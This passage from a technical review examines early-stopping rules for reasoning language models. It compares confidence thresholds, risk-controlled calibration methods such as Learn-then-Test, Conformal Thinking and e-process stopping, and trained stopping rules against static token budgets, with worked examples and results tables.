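The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random and recalculates the difference between the rule and the frontier on each set. Comparing the two on the same questions removes most of the noise caused by some sets being harder than others. Song and colleagues redraw whole groups of related questions because the answers to such questions tend to be right or wrong together, and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, redrawing whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

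Song and colleagues conclude that confidence thresholds set on labelled data fall below the frontier on the two four-pass models. The intervals support this for the entropy rule, but for the top-probability rule they extend slightly above zero on both models. It is safer to conclude only that the top-probability rule showed no advantage over fixed depth and may be up to about a point worse. With this many comparisons, an interval that barely excludes zero, such as the margin rule's on LEV-2.6B, is weak evidence by itself. The intervals also don't include variation from retraining the models.

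Pooling panels can itself produce a gain. With the three tuning panels pooled, the agreement rule put LEV-2.6B 1.4 points above the frontier (0.6 to 2.1). Separately, the distances were +1.8 on Kev-Seen, +1.0 on Kev-Transfer and −0.3 on Kev-Skills, which average less than one point. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rule used 44% of full depth on Kev-Seen, where extra passes add little, and 85% on Kev-Skills, where they add a lot. An operator who knows where each request comes from could get this extra gain by setting one fixed depth per source.

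After fixing all the settings, Song and colleagues ran the agreement rule once on separate test questions from the two held-out panels. The distances were +0.5 points for LEV-1.4B (0.1 to 0.9), +0.1 for LEV-2.6B (−0.4 to 0.5) and +0.9 for LEV-3B (0.6 to 1.2), close to the earlier results.

### Why confidence earns back so little

A threshold that works on the calibration set can be too lenient elsewhere. On the calibration set, the questions that LEV-2.6B's top-probability rule stopped after one pass had an average top probability of 95.3%, and 94.8% of the answers were correct. On Kev-Breadth, the average probability was 90.0%, but only 77.1% were correct. Song and colleagues' rule sets its threshold by agreement on unlabelled questions. Setting a top-probability threshold the same way moved LEV-2.6B's held-out result from 0.4 points below the frontier to 0.1 points above it.

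Even with better thresholds, confidence after the first pass barely predicts which wrong answers later passes will fix. Song and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random pair of cases in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For LEV-2.6B, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the panel. Among the wrong answers, it separated those that later passes fixed from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.61.

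Stopping rules could still improve a lot in principle. On the tuning panels, a hindsight oracle that stopped LEV-2.6B at the first correct answer would reach 85.9% accuracy with a compute use of 0.34, compared with 77.4% accuracy at full depth.

### A model with only two depths

Nearly every rule in the table beats fixed depth on LEV-3B, including the top-probability rule, which did not on the other models. LEV-3B has only two depths, so its fixed-depth frontier is a straight line. Any random split of questions between one pass and two falls on that line, so there is no spreading loss. If every request held one question and all requests were equally long, the frontier and random stopping would be the same control, and any rule that picked better than chance would beat both.

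The gain is still real for someone who runs LEV-3B, because they have no better fixed option. But it doesn't show that confidence works better in LEV-3B than in LEV-2.6B. The AUROC for finding fixable errors was lower in LEV-3B, at 0.54 against 0.61 on LevBench and 0.43 against 0.49 on Kev-Breadth.

Song and colleagues also trained a version of LEV-3B with three passes. The second pass added about 6.5 points and the third 0.5, which gave the frontier a sharp bend. The agreement rule's lead over fixed depth fell from 1.0 points to 0.2, with an interval from −0.3 to +0.6. Other things may have changed too, since this is a different model, but the fall is what one would expect from the spreading loss.

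### When the frontier itself is weak

A rule can also look better because the model's early answers are bad. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained LEV-2.6B only on the answer after the last pass, which cut its one-pass accuracy on the held-out panels from 50.5% to 38.4%. The agreement rule then reached 64.4% accuracy at 0.82 compute, compared with 64.6% at 0.76 on the standard model. Although the rule was less accurate and used more compute, its lead over fixed depth rose from 0.2 to 1.1 points because the fixed depths had also become worse. Distances to the frontier are therefore comparable only between rules on the same model.

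*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* used both controls on models that choose a depth for every token. In one 140-million-parameter model, shuffling the chosen depths among tokens raised the prediction error by 0.0083 bits per byte. Replacing them with a uniform depth of the same mean raised it by only 0.0048. The difference of 0.0035 is again a spreading loss, but here the benefit of matching depths to tokens was larger than that loss.

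Choosing a depth for each token may be easier than choosing one for each question. In the same study, Ouro's built-in gate, at its earliest-stopping setting, beat a random mix of two and three passes by 0.30 bits per byte. The 18.5% of tokens that it stopped after one pass would have gained almost nothing from the other three passes, while most of the remaining tokens needed at least two. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) also found that stopping token by token gave higher accuracy than fixed depth at every mean depth tested on grade-school mathematics, with both the smaller Ouro model and Huginn, another looped model.

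## Counting false stops under an error limit

An operator deploying a stopping rule often starts with an error limit, such as a wrong early answer on at most 5% of questions, and then looks for the threshold that uses the least compute while staying within it. The same rule on the same questions can have a false-stop rate of 2.5% or 12%, depending on how one counts false stops, so the counting method can determine whether a threshold meets the limit.

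### One set of counts, several rates

Suppose a rule stops the model early on 500 of 1,000 questions and lets it finish reasoning on the rest. The model would solve 800 of the 1,000 if it always finished reasoning.

| | Both right | Only full reasoning right | Only the rule right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 430 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 500 |
| Ran to the end | 345 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 500 |
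| All questions | 775 | 25 | 10 | 190 | 1,000 |

The rule stops with a wrong answer on 60 questions. More reasoning would have corrected 25 of these answers, and the other 35 would have stayed wrong. On another 10 questions, the rule stops at a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong early stops among all questions | 60 / 1,000 | 6% | How often does a user get a wrong early answer? |
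| Wrong early stops among early stops | 60 / 500 | 12% | How far can one trust an answer that came early? |
| Lost-correct risk | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% | How much accuracy can early stopping cost at most? |
| Lost questions among solvable ones | 25 / 800 | 3.1% | How often does stopping spoil a question the model can solve? |
| Lost questions among wrong early stops | 25 / 60 | 42% | How many wrong early answers would more reasoning have fixed? |
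| Fall in accuracy | (25 − 10) / 1,000 | 1.5 points | What is the net effect on accuracy? |

Dong and colleagues limit the lost-correct risk. Questions that full reasoning gets wrong can't raise this risk, so it measures only the harm from stopping. Accuracy can't fall by more than this risk, because any questions gained by stopping offset some of the loss. Under a 5% limit, the rule in the example passes by this measure but fails if all 60 wrong stops count.

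These two measures differ widely for the stopping rule in *GLOBE* (2026). On BFCL v4 Live, a benchmark of calls to software tools, the rule stopped early with a wrong call on 16.8% of all items, but on only 4.17% of the items that full reasoning got right. At least three quarters of the wrong stops were therefore probably on items that full reasoning also got wrong. The rule also corrected 9.56% of the items that full reasoning got wrong, but subtracting 4.17% from 9.56% doesn't give the change in accuracy because the two percentages have different denominators.

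*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports the share of early stops with wrong answers that full reasoning would have corrected. This share was 42.4% for stops triggered by a confidence signal and 54.8% for those triggered by repeated answers. These figures help diagnose a signal, but they don't show how often it fails. A rule that stopped early with a wrong answer on two of 1,000 questions, one of them correctable, would score 50%.

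A limit on the share of early stops that are wrong is harder to enforce than the other limits. A stricter threshold normally reduces the number of wrong stops, but it also reduces total stops, so the ratio can rise. If a stricter threshold in the example left 100 stops, 15 of them wrong, the share would rise from 12% to 15%, even though wrong stops would fall to 1.5% of all questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gets around this by requiring that wrong stops minus the permitted share of all stops be at most zero on average. With a 10% limit, the example gives 60 − 0.10 × 500 = 10, so the stopping rule fails.

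In one procedure from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), a false positive is any stop before the natural end of the trace on a well-posed question, even if the answer is correct. If all 1,000 questions are well posed and 500 are stopped early, the false positive rate is 50%, although 440 of those 500 answers are correct.

### Stopping when confident and giving up

Wang and colleagues' method, Conformal Thinking, limits two kinds of error with two thresholds. The upper threshold ends the reasoning when the model is confident, and the model then returns its answer. The loss is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and its average over all validation questions is the 6% rate in the example. An appendix divides by the number of answered questions instead, which changes the rate when the method also declines questions. Declining a question cannot increase the number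 of wrong answers among all questions, but it can raise their share among answered questions if it removes more right answers than wrong ones.

The lower threshold ends the reasoning without an answer when the model seems unlikely to succeed. A constant lower threshold would catch only traces whose confidence drops, so Wang and colleagues make the required confidence rise as the trace gets longer:

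λ₋ = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(ω − *sB*))).

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and *B* is the token budget. The required confidence rises from near *l* towards *u* as the model uses its budget. The parameter *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between *l* and *u*. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, a model that has used half its budget needs a confidence above 0.45 to continue.

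A give-up is false if the model already had the right answer or would have found it by continuing. Wang and colleagues define the loss as the share of the current and remaining checkpoints at which the model's answer is right. If the method gives up at the sixth of ten checkpoints and the answer would have been right at the ninth and tenth, the loss is 0.4. If the answer would have been right only at the tenth, the loss is 0.2, although full reasoning would have solved the question. An average loss of 5% could mean false give-ups on as many as 25% of all questions, if each had a loss of 0.2.

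False give-ups also don't appear in rates that count only wrong answers. Suppose the rule in the example gives up on 100 of the 500 questions it now lets run to the end, and full reasoning would have solved 20 of them. The rates of 6% and 12% stay the same, but accuracy falls by a further 2 points, and the lost-correct risk rises from 2.5% to 4.5% if a missing answer counts as a lost question.

### Choosing the thresholds on validation questions

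Many thresholds may meet the error limit, so Conformal Thinking also measures wasted compute. For confident stops, the waste is the share of the budget spent after the first correct answer. If the answer is first right at the fourth of ten checkpoints and the rule stops at the seventh, the waste is 0.3. For give-ups, the waste is the share of the budget spent on checkpoints with a wrong answer, so giving up at the sixth checkpoint after six wrong answers gives a waste of 0.6.

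The method then tries every combination of signal and threshold on labelled validation questions. For each combination, it computes the average loss and adds a safety margin, because a threshold can look safe on a small sample by luck. It discards combinations whose total exceeds the error limit and keeps the one with the least waste. To use both thresholds, it sets the upper one first and then chooses the lower one with the upper one fixed, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is less rigorous than testing all pairs. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For *n* questions and confidence 1 − δ, it is

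√( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* ).

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions were 1,011 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 1,189 other mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 304 image-based problems from MathVision.

They checked whether the limits held by running Qwen3-8B on AIME with 40 random splits, each with 50 validation questions. They tried every limit from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. Without the margin, the average risk on the test questions stayed within the limit, but many individual splits exceeded it, especially for false give-ups. With the margin, the realised risk stayed below the limit.

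That success is partly due to the size of the margin. With 50 questions and 95% confidence, it is 17.3 percentage points, so a threshold with no errors on all 50 questions would still fail a 5% limit. The experiment provides good evidence about loose limits but little about strict ones. The margin is also valid only for a single combination chosen in advance, while the method picks the best of many. Wang and colleagues point out that dividing δ by the number of combinations would correct for this, but they didn't do so in their experiments. With 100 combinations, the correction would increase the margin to 27.6 points.

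Wang and colleagues show the savings as curves of accuracy against tokens. They mixed AIME and GPQA questions so that Qwen3-8B could solve three quarters, half or one quarter of them. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold accounted for nearly all of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached the confidence needed to stop and ran to the cap. Adding the lower threshold in these cases saved tokens at similar accuracy.

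No signal was the most efficient at every error limit, so the method can choose a different one for each. The signals it chose on validation questions generally saved tokens on test questions too. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, it consistently chose a classifier that reads hidden states. Wang and colleagues had trained that classifier on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, which appear to overlap with the test questions, so its advantage there may be inflated.

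### Learn-then-Test

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it allows for any loss between 0 and 1. When each question is simply lost or not lost, one can calculate the probability of the observed count exactly. Dong and colleagues do this with Learn-then-Test, a general method for choosing settings under an error limit from *Learn then Test* (2021). For an error limit α and a confidence of 1 − δ, their procedure works as follows:

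1. Fix the candidate thresholds and put them in order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, before looking at any calibration labels.
2. For the first threshold, count the lost questions *k* among the *n* calibration questions.
3. Calculate the probability of *k* or fewer losses if the true risk were exactly α. This is the p-value, Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*], where Bin is the binomial distribution.
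4. If the p-value is at most δ, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, end the testing.
5. Deploy the accepted threshold with the lowest cost, or full reasoning if that is cheaper.

Here is an example with 200 calibration questions, a 5% limit and 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Questions lost | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.00004 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.0004 | Accept |
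| 0.85 | 3 | 0.009 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.124 | Reject and end the testing |
| 0.75 | 4 | Not calculated | Not tested |

The threshold of 0.75, with four losses among 200 questions and a p-value of 0.026, would pass, but it is not tested because an earlier threshold failed. Stopping at the first failure lets the procedure test many thresholds without lowering δ. To accept any unsafe threshold, it must first accept the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one may end the testing too soon.

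The usual alternative to testing thresholds in a fixed order is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. When Dong and colleagues did this with their 101 thresholds, the average token saving of their trained rule fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. When they kept the fixed order but replaced the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, the saving fell to 0.9%. The choice of test mattered less at looser limits. At a 20% limit, the saving was 59.2% with the binomial test and 53.4% with Hoeffding's inequality.

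The binomial test still needs a minimum number of questions. If n questions produce no losses, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the error limit. For a 5% limit, 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 questions without a loss. A 1% limit requires 299. Accordingly, Dong and colleagues found that no early-stopping threshold passed with 25 or 50 calibration questions.

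In practice, 59 questions are rarely enough. A rule with a true loss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of losing none of them. With 200 questions and up to four losses allowed, its chance of passing is 63%.

Dong and colleagues found that the risk on held-out questions exceeded the 5% limit in 3.6% of combinations of rule, setting and random split, which is consistent with the 95% confidence level. The guarantee applies to the average over future questions of the same kind, so it doesn't make any particular answer 95% reliable.

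*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already applied Learn-then-Test to reasoning traces. Its main version limits the risk that the early answer differs from the final one, so it can be calibrated without knowing the correct answers. In the example of 1,000 questions, the two answers differ on at least the 35 questions where only one is right. They may also differ on some or all of the 35 where both are wrong, so the rate of disagreement is between 3.5% and 7%.

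Wu and colleagues also tried a version based on correctness, but it was overconfident. Even a threshold that never stops early can exceed a limit on wrong answers, because the model fails some questions even with full reasoning. That threshold always meets a limit on disagreement with the full-reasoning answer. Their rules cut thinking tokens by up to 60% on questions like those used for calibration, but the test set had only 50 questions.

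*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies the same test to a scorer that updates while the model reasons. The guarantee still holds because the calibration run includes those updates.

### A limit on expected risk

Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer questions and gives a weaker guarantee. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate mobile apps. It accepts a threshold if

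(total calibration loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next question. If there are no losses, 19 questions are enough for a 5% limit, because 1/(*n* + 1) is 5% when *n* = 19.

The guarantee is weaker because it only limits the average risk. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states that this average is taken over the calibration questions and the test question together. If many operators each drew their own calibration set, their average risk would be at most 5%, but some could have a threshold with a much higher risk. A threshold with a true risk of 10% produces no losses on 19 questions 13.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% of the time on 59 questions. An operator who calibrates once and then serves a million requests has more reason to want the stricter guarantee.

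Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss on any question. Lost-correct risk can violate this, because a model's answer may be right early on, then wrong, then right again. A looser threshold could stop while the answer is first right, and a more cautious one could stop later, when it is wrong. Learn-then-Test does not have this requirement.

| Method, for a 5% limit | Fewest error-free questions | Errors allowed in 200 |
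|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (expected risk) | 19 | 9 |
| Binomial test in fixed order, 95% confidence | 59 | 4 |
| Binomial test with δ divided among 101 thresholds | 149 | 1 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for one threshold, 95% confidence | 600 | None can pass |

### Betting against a false alarm

All these methods need labelled questions similar to those the model will face. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim propose a rule called CES that avoids this requirement by testing each trace as the model writes it.

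CES uses an e-process, which one can think of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the stopping signal is rising. After each checkpoint, the wealth changes to

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the new evidence, between −1 and 1, and *b*ₜ is the share of wealth at stake, which CES sets from earlier evidence only. If the signal has no tendency to rise, the bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 0.1, CES stops when the wealth reaches 10, and the chance of such a false alarm is at most 10% over the whole trace. Checking at every step doesn't raise this chance, unlike the repeated Beta test in majority voting.

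Suppose the evidence is 0.5 at every checkpoint. CES has no earlier evidence to base its first bet on, so it stakes nothing and the wealth stays at 1. It stakes 0.4 at the second checkpoint, which raises the wealth to 1.2, and the maximum of 0.5 from then on. The wealth is 1.5 after three checkpoints, 2.9 after six, 5.7 after nine and 11.2 after twelve, so CES stops at the twelfth. If the evidence at the seventh checkpoint were −0.5 instead, the wealth would drop from 2.9 to 2.2, and CES would stop at the fourteenth.

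The main signal is the number of consecutive checkpoints with the same answer, capped at eight. Evidence for returning the answer is how far this signal exceeds its slow-moving average. Whenever the signal falls, a second e-process accumulates evidence for giving up.

A false alarm here is a stop without a systematic rise in the signal, which is different from a stop on a wrong answer. If a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, the signal does rise, and Ville's inequality does not limit how often CES stops there. Lee, Han and Kim say this explicitly and recommend a further calibration step for anyone who needs a limit on wrong answers. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes for majority votes and has a similar restriction, since its guarantee is about the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

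### CES against Conformal Thinking

Lee, Han and Kim compared CES with Conformal Thinking on all 12 pairings of three models with four mathematics datasets. They used 40 random splits, with 50 validation questions for Conformal Thinking and none for CES. To draw the curves, they varied α from 0.0001 to 0.95 for CES and the error limit from 5% to 100% in five-point steps for Conformal Thinking. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that each method reached within a given share of full token use. The CES figures use repeated answers as the signal, and the Conformal Thinking figures use whichever of three signals did best at that budget.

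| Token use, at most | CES with give-ups | Conformal Thinking with give-ups | CES without give-ups | Conformal Thinking without give-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.7 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| 40% | 51.7 | 39.8 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| 60% | 61.6 | 44.5 | 63.7 | 61.4 |
| 80% | 67.7 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 68.3 |

Full reasoning averaged 72.6%. CES led Conformal Thinking by a wide margin when both methods could give up, but by only 0.6 to 2.3 points when they couldn't. Most of the large gap therefore comes from how Conformal Thinking gives up. With two of its three signals, its accuracy with give-ups never exceeded 45%, even with no token limit. The small validation sets probably contributed, since strict error limits are often impossible to meet with 50 questions. An operator could use full reasoning when a limit can't be met, but these curves don't seem to include that option.

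CES also depends heavily on its signal. When the signal was the model's confidence, CES without give-ups had no operating point at or below 70% of full token use. Confidence tends to level off once a trace is on track, so it stays close to its own average and the wealth hardly grows.

The comparison doesn't show how an operator would choose α without labelled questions, because each figure in the table is the best accuracy found within a token budget after trying many values of α. The operator also can't infer the error rate from α. With α = 0.1, CES stopped on a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected in 25.6% of all questions, or 36.3% of those that full reasoning solved. With α = 0.01, the figures fell to 13.5% and 19.2%, still far above α.

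The limit on the probability of a false alarm is weaker than α. The slow-moving average lags behind the signal, so the evidence can be positive on average during a gradual drift. To allow for this, Lee, Han and Kim replace α with α*c*, where *c* is an upper limit on the average wealth at the end of a trace. Their estimates of *c* for returning an answer range from 158 to 1,118 across the 12 pairs. With α = 0.01, the limit on the probability of a false alarm is then between 1.58 and 11.18, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

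## A trained stopping rule against one token budget for every question

A static budget needs no classifier and only one probe per question, so a more elaborate stopping rule is worth adding only if it saves more.

Earlier papers report different results on whether adaptive rules beat a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues, who developed Conformal Thinking, state that an adaptive rule reaches the same accuracy as a fixed budget with fewer tokens. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that predicts from hidden states how likely the model is to answer each question correctly at different lengths, and divides a total budget accordingly. The method beat an equal split when the average was between 16 and 96 tokens per question, but did worse at larger budgets.

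*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) also used a fixed budget as a baseline and compared whole curves of accuracy against tokens. An operator has to choose one point on such a curve, so Dong and colleagues used calibration questions to set a static budget and a trained rule under the same error limit, then compared how much each saved. They published their study in July 2026 and substantially revised it in November. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

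### Setting up the comparison

The study covers four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B. The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. All four answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subject areas. Qwen3-8B also answered AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and both Qwen3 models answered GPQA-Diamond. This makes 15 settings, each a pair of model and benchmark.

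Each model wrote one complete trace per question. Dong and colleagues then recorded what a probe would return at 14 checkpoints, spaced more closely near the start of the trace. They could use these records to replay any stopping rule without running the models again.

The trained rule is a logistic regression that estimates, at each checkpoint, whether it is safe to stop. It uses eight features:

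- two for position, which are the logarithm of the number of tokens so far and the index of the checkpoint;
- two for confidence, which are the average log-probability and the average entropy of the tokens in the provisional answer;
- three for stability, which are whether the answer repeats the previous one, how many checkpoints in a row have returned it, and what share of all probes so far have returned it;
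- one for backtracking, which is the density of expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the trace.

The rule stops at the first checkpoint where the estimate reaches a threshold. Its training questions are separate from the questions used for calibration and testing.

On the problem about Darrell's and Allen's ages, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers were correct from 512 onward. With a static budget of 384 tokens, it answers 119 instead of 109, so it misses a question that it gets right with full reasoning. With a budget of 512 tokens, it answers correctly and uses 512 reasoning tokens plus the few tokens of the answer. A trained rule that stops at the same point uses slightly more compute, because it also runs the probes at 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens.

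For each setting, Dong and colleagues randomly split the questions into a calibration half and a test half 50 times. On the calibration half, they used Learn-then-Test to find the budgets and thresholds that keep the lost-correct risk within 5%, then kept the budget and the threshold that used the fewest tokens. On the test half, they measured how many tokens each one saved compared with full reasoning. The increment is the trained rule's saving minus the static budget's. It shows which policy uses fewer tokens under the same risk limit, rather than which is more accurate at matched average compute.

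### Which policy saved more

The table gives the average savings at a 5% limit as a percentage of all generated tokens, assuming that each probe adds only the tokens in its answer. The last column gives the range of savings across the middle 95% of the 50 splits.

| Benchmark and model | Static budget | Trained rule | Increment | Range over splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 45.7 | +11.7 | +2.7 to +18.5 |
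| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 50.6 | +17.0 | +9.1 to +25.1 |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B | 16.5 | 8.2 | −8.2 | −12.4 to −2.7 |
| GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −1.7 to −1.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 25.2 | +11.5 | +0.8 to +22.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3 | 28.7 | +10.4 | +0.3 to +19.6 |
| MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B | 22.9 | 18.8 | −4.1 | −18.4 to +10.7 |
| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | 21.2 | 14.9 | −6.2 | −15.4 to +4.0 |
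| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 26.0 | −5.2 | −14.6 to +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 19.2 | −14.3 | −23.4 to −5.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen-7B | 24.2 | 19.8 | −4.4 | −11.0 to +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2 | 23.9 | −6.3 | −12.5 to −1.0 |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | 18.7 | 29.1 | +10.4 | −0.4 to +22.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 11.0 | +7.0 | −1.6 to +14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 19.2 | +14.6 | +0.5 to +27.4 |

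The trained rule saved more in seven settings and the static budget in eight. On average, the trained rule saved 22.7% and the static budget 20.5%, but the gap was much larger in some settings. With Qwen3-32B, the trained rule saved 17.0 points more on GSM8K and 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. In six settings, the range of differences across splits includes zero, so which method saved more depended on which questions were in the calibration half.

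Both policies saved tokens but lowered accuracy. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.8% with the static budget and 93.9% with the trained rule. On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 82.3% to 79.7% and 79.6%, respectively. Because the two policies lost almost the same accuracy, the increments in these settings are real differences in efficiency.

The GPQA-Diamond result is less clear. The calibration half has only 99 questions, so a setting can lose at most one and still pass the binomial test. The static budget therefore had to be set very cautiously. With Qwen3-32B, it lost 1.0% of the test questions, while the trained rule lost 1.8%. Dong and colleagues estimate that at equal realised risk the increment would be only 3.7 points instead of 14.6.

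The increment also depends on the choice of candidate budgets. The static budgets in the table come from a fine grid, with a candidate every 128 tokens up to 1,024 and every 256 tokens after that. If the static budget could use only the trained rule's 14 checkpoints, its average saving would fall from 20.5% to 17.8%, and the average increment would rise from 2.2 to 4.9 points. This is because the coarser grid often has no budget with an error just under the limit, so the static budget's error has to be well below it. With R1-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, the trained rule would even appear slightly ahead.

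Rules that use a single signal did worse than either policy. Dong and colleagues tested four signals: the confidence of the provisional answer, its entropy, the number of consecutive checkpoints with the same answer, and a sudden rise in confidence. They certified the four rules together and chose the accepted threshold that used the fewest tokens. It saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings, and in 12 at a 15% limit. The rules are simplified versions of published methods, so the result can't be used to rank the original systems.

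### Questions the model gets wrong anyway

A static budget saves tokens without reducing accuracy when it cuts off long traces on questions the model would get wrong even with full reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, such questions make up 3.2% of GSM8K, 17.7% of MMLU-Pro and 37.3% of GPQA-Diamond.

A rule that requires signs of a correct answer before stopping tends to use the most tokens on these questions, because the signs may never come. Dong and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on a safe-to-stop label, which marks a checkpoint as safe if the current answer is correct or if full reasoning ends with a wrong answer. In the July version, they had trained it to predict only whether the current answer was correct. *ESTAR* (2026) uses a label that is positive if the current answer matches the final one.

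| Current answer | Final answer | Correct now | Safe to stop | Matches the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | No | No | No |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | No | Yes | No |

Of the three labels, only the safe-to-stop label is negative exactly when stopping would make the model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. A classifier trained on it can learn that it is often good to stop when a trace is long and its answers are unstable, since the model is unlikely to succeed by continuing. The matching label can be computed without knowing the correct answers, but it counts stopping as a mistake even when the model would only have moved from one wrong answer to another.

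The safe-to-stop label suits an operator who must always return an answer. It doesn't make the answer more trustworthy, because a rule trained on it will return a wrong answer early if it predicts that the model will fail.

### Answers that settle late

An answer settles at the first checkpoint from which every later probe is correct. The table shows when answers settle for Qwen3-32B. Its two columns on settling count only questions the model answers correctly with full reasoning.

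| Benchmark | Correct at the first probe and at the end | Half have settled by | 90% have settled by | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1% | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | +17.0 |
| MATH-500 | 34.6% | 512 tokens | 3,072 tokens | +10.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 0 tokens | 2,048 tokens | −14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.8% | 1,024 tokens | 5,835 tokens | +14.6 |

A static budget has to be long enough for almost all the answers that settle late. On MATH-500, a budget of 3,072 tokens would still cut off about one in ten of the questions that the model can solve, more than a 5% limit allows. A longer budget wastes thousands of tokens on questions whose answers settled by token 512, if their traces run that long. A rule that can tell which answers have settled early avoids this waste.

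MMLU-Pro has a similar spread, so a wide spread is not enough. The trained rule must also identify the questions that need more time, and its features were poor predictors of this on MMLU-Pro. Removing the two confidence features increased the saving there by 1.1 to 7.2 points for all four models. With Qwen3-32B, the two position features alone saved 29.1%, compared with 19.2% for all eight features. The position features are identical for every question at a given checkpoint, so a classifier that uses only them stops every question at the same place and is equivalent to a static budget with some unnecessary probes.

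A few confident mistakes could explain why extra features made the rule worse. The error limit allows few losses, so if the classifier gives high stopping scores to several questions that still need reasoning, the threshold has to be set above those scores. The rule then stops later on many other questions too. Multiple-choice answers may make such mistakes more likely, because a model can assign high probability to one letter before it has done any of the reasoning.

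The amount of training data probably also contributed. When Dong and colleagues trained the classifier on questions from all the benchmarks together, its saving on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B rose from 19.2% to 28.1%, closing more than half of the gap to the static budget's 33.4%. On GPQA-Diamond with the same model, however, pooling the training questions cut the saving from 19.2% to 2.9%.

In the July version, Dong and colleagues suggested that how often a model's answers switch between right and wrong can predict where a trained rule helps. They were discussing trained rules and single-signal rules, and the prediction doesn't carry over well to static budgets. Answers switched most often with R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, at 10.2% of questions, but the static budget saved more there than the trained rule. The trained rule also isn't always better on free-form mathematics. It did better than the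 static budget on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models but worse with both R1 models.

### What a probe costs

The savings so far assume that the server keeps the processed trace in memory, branches off to generate a provisional answer, and then resumes from the same point. This arrangement is called a KV-cache fork, after the cache that stores the model's intermediate results. Without it, each probe has to send the prompt and the reasoning so far to the model again, and an operator who uses a commercial API may have to pay for that input. The cost of a question, measured in output tokens, is then

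cost = *n* + Σⱼ [ *a*ⱼ + *p* (*P* + *B*ⱼ) ],

where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes and the sum runs over all probes made. For probe *j*, *a*ⱼ is the length of the provisional answer and *B*ⱼ is the length of the reasoning so far. *P* is the length of the prompt, and *p* is the price of a re-sent input token relative to an output token.

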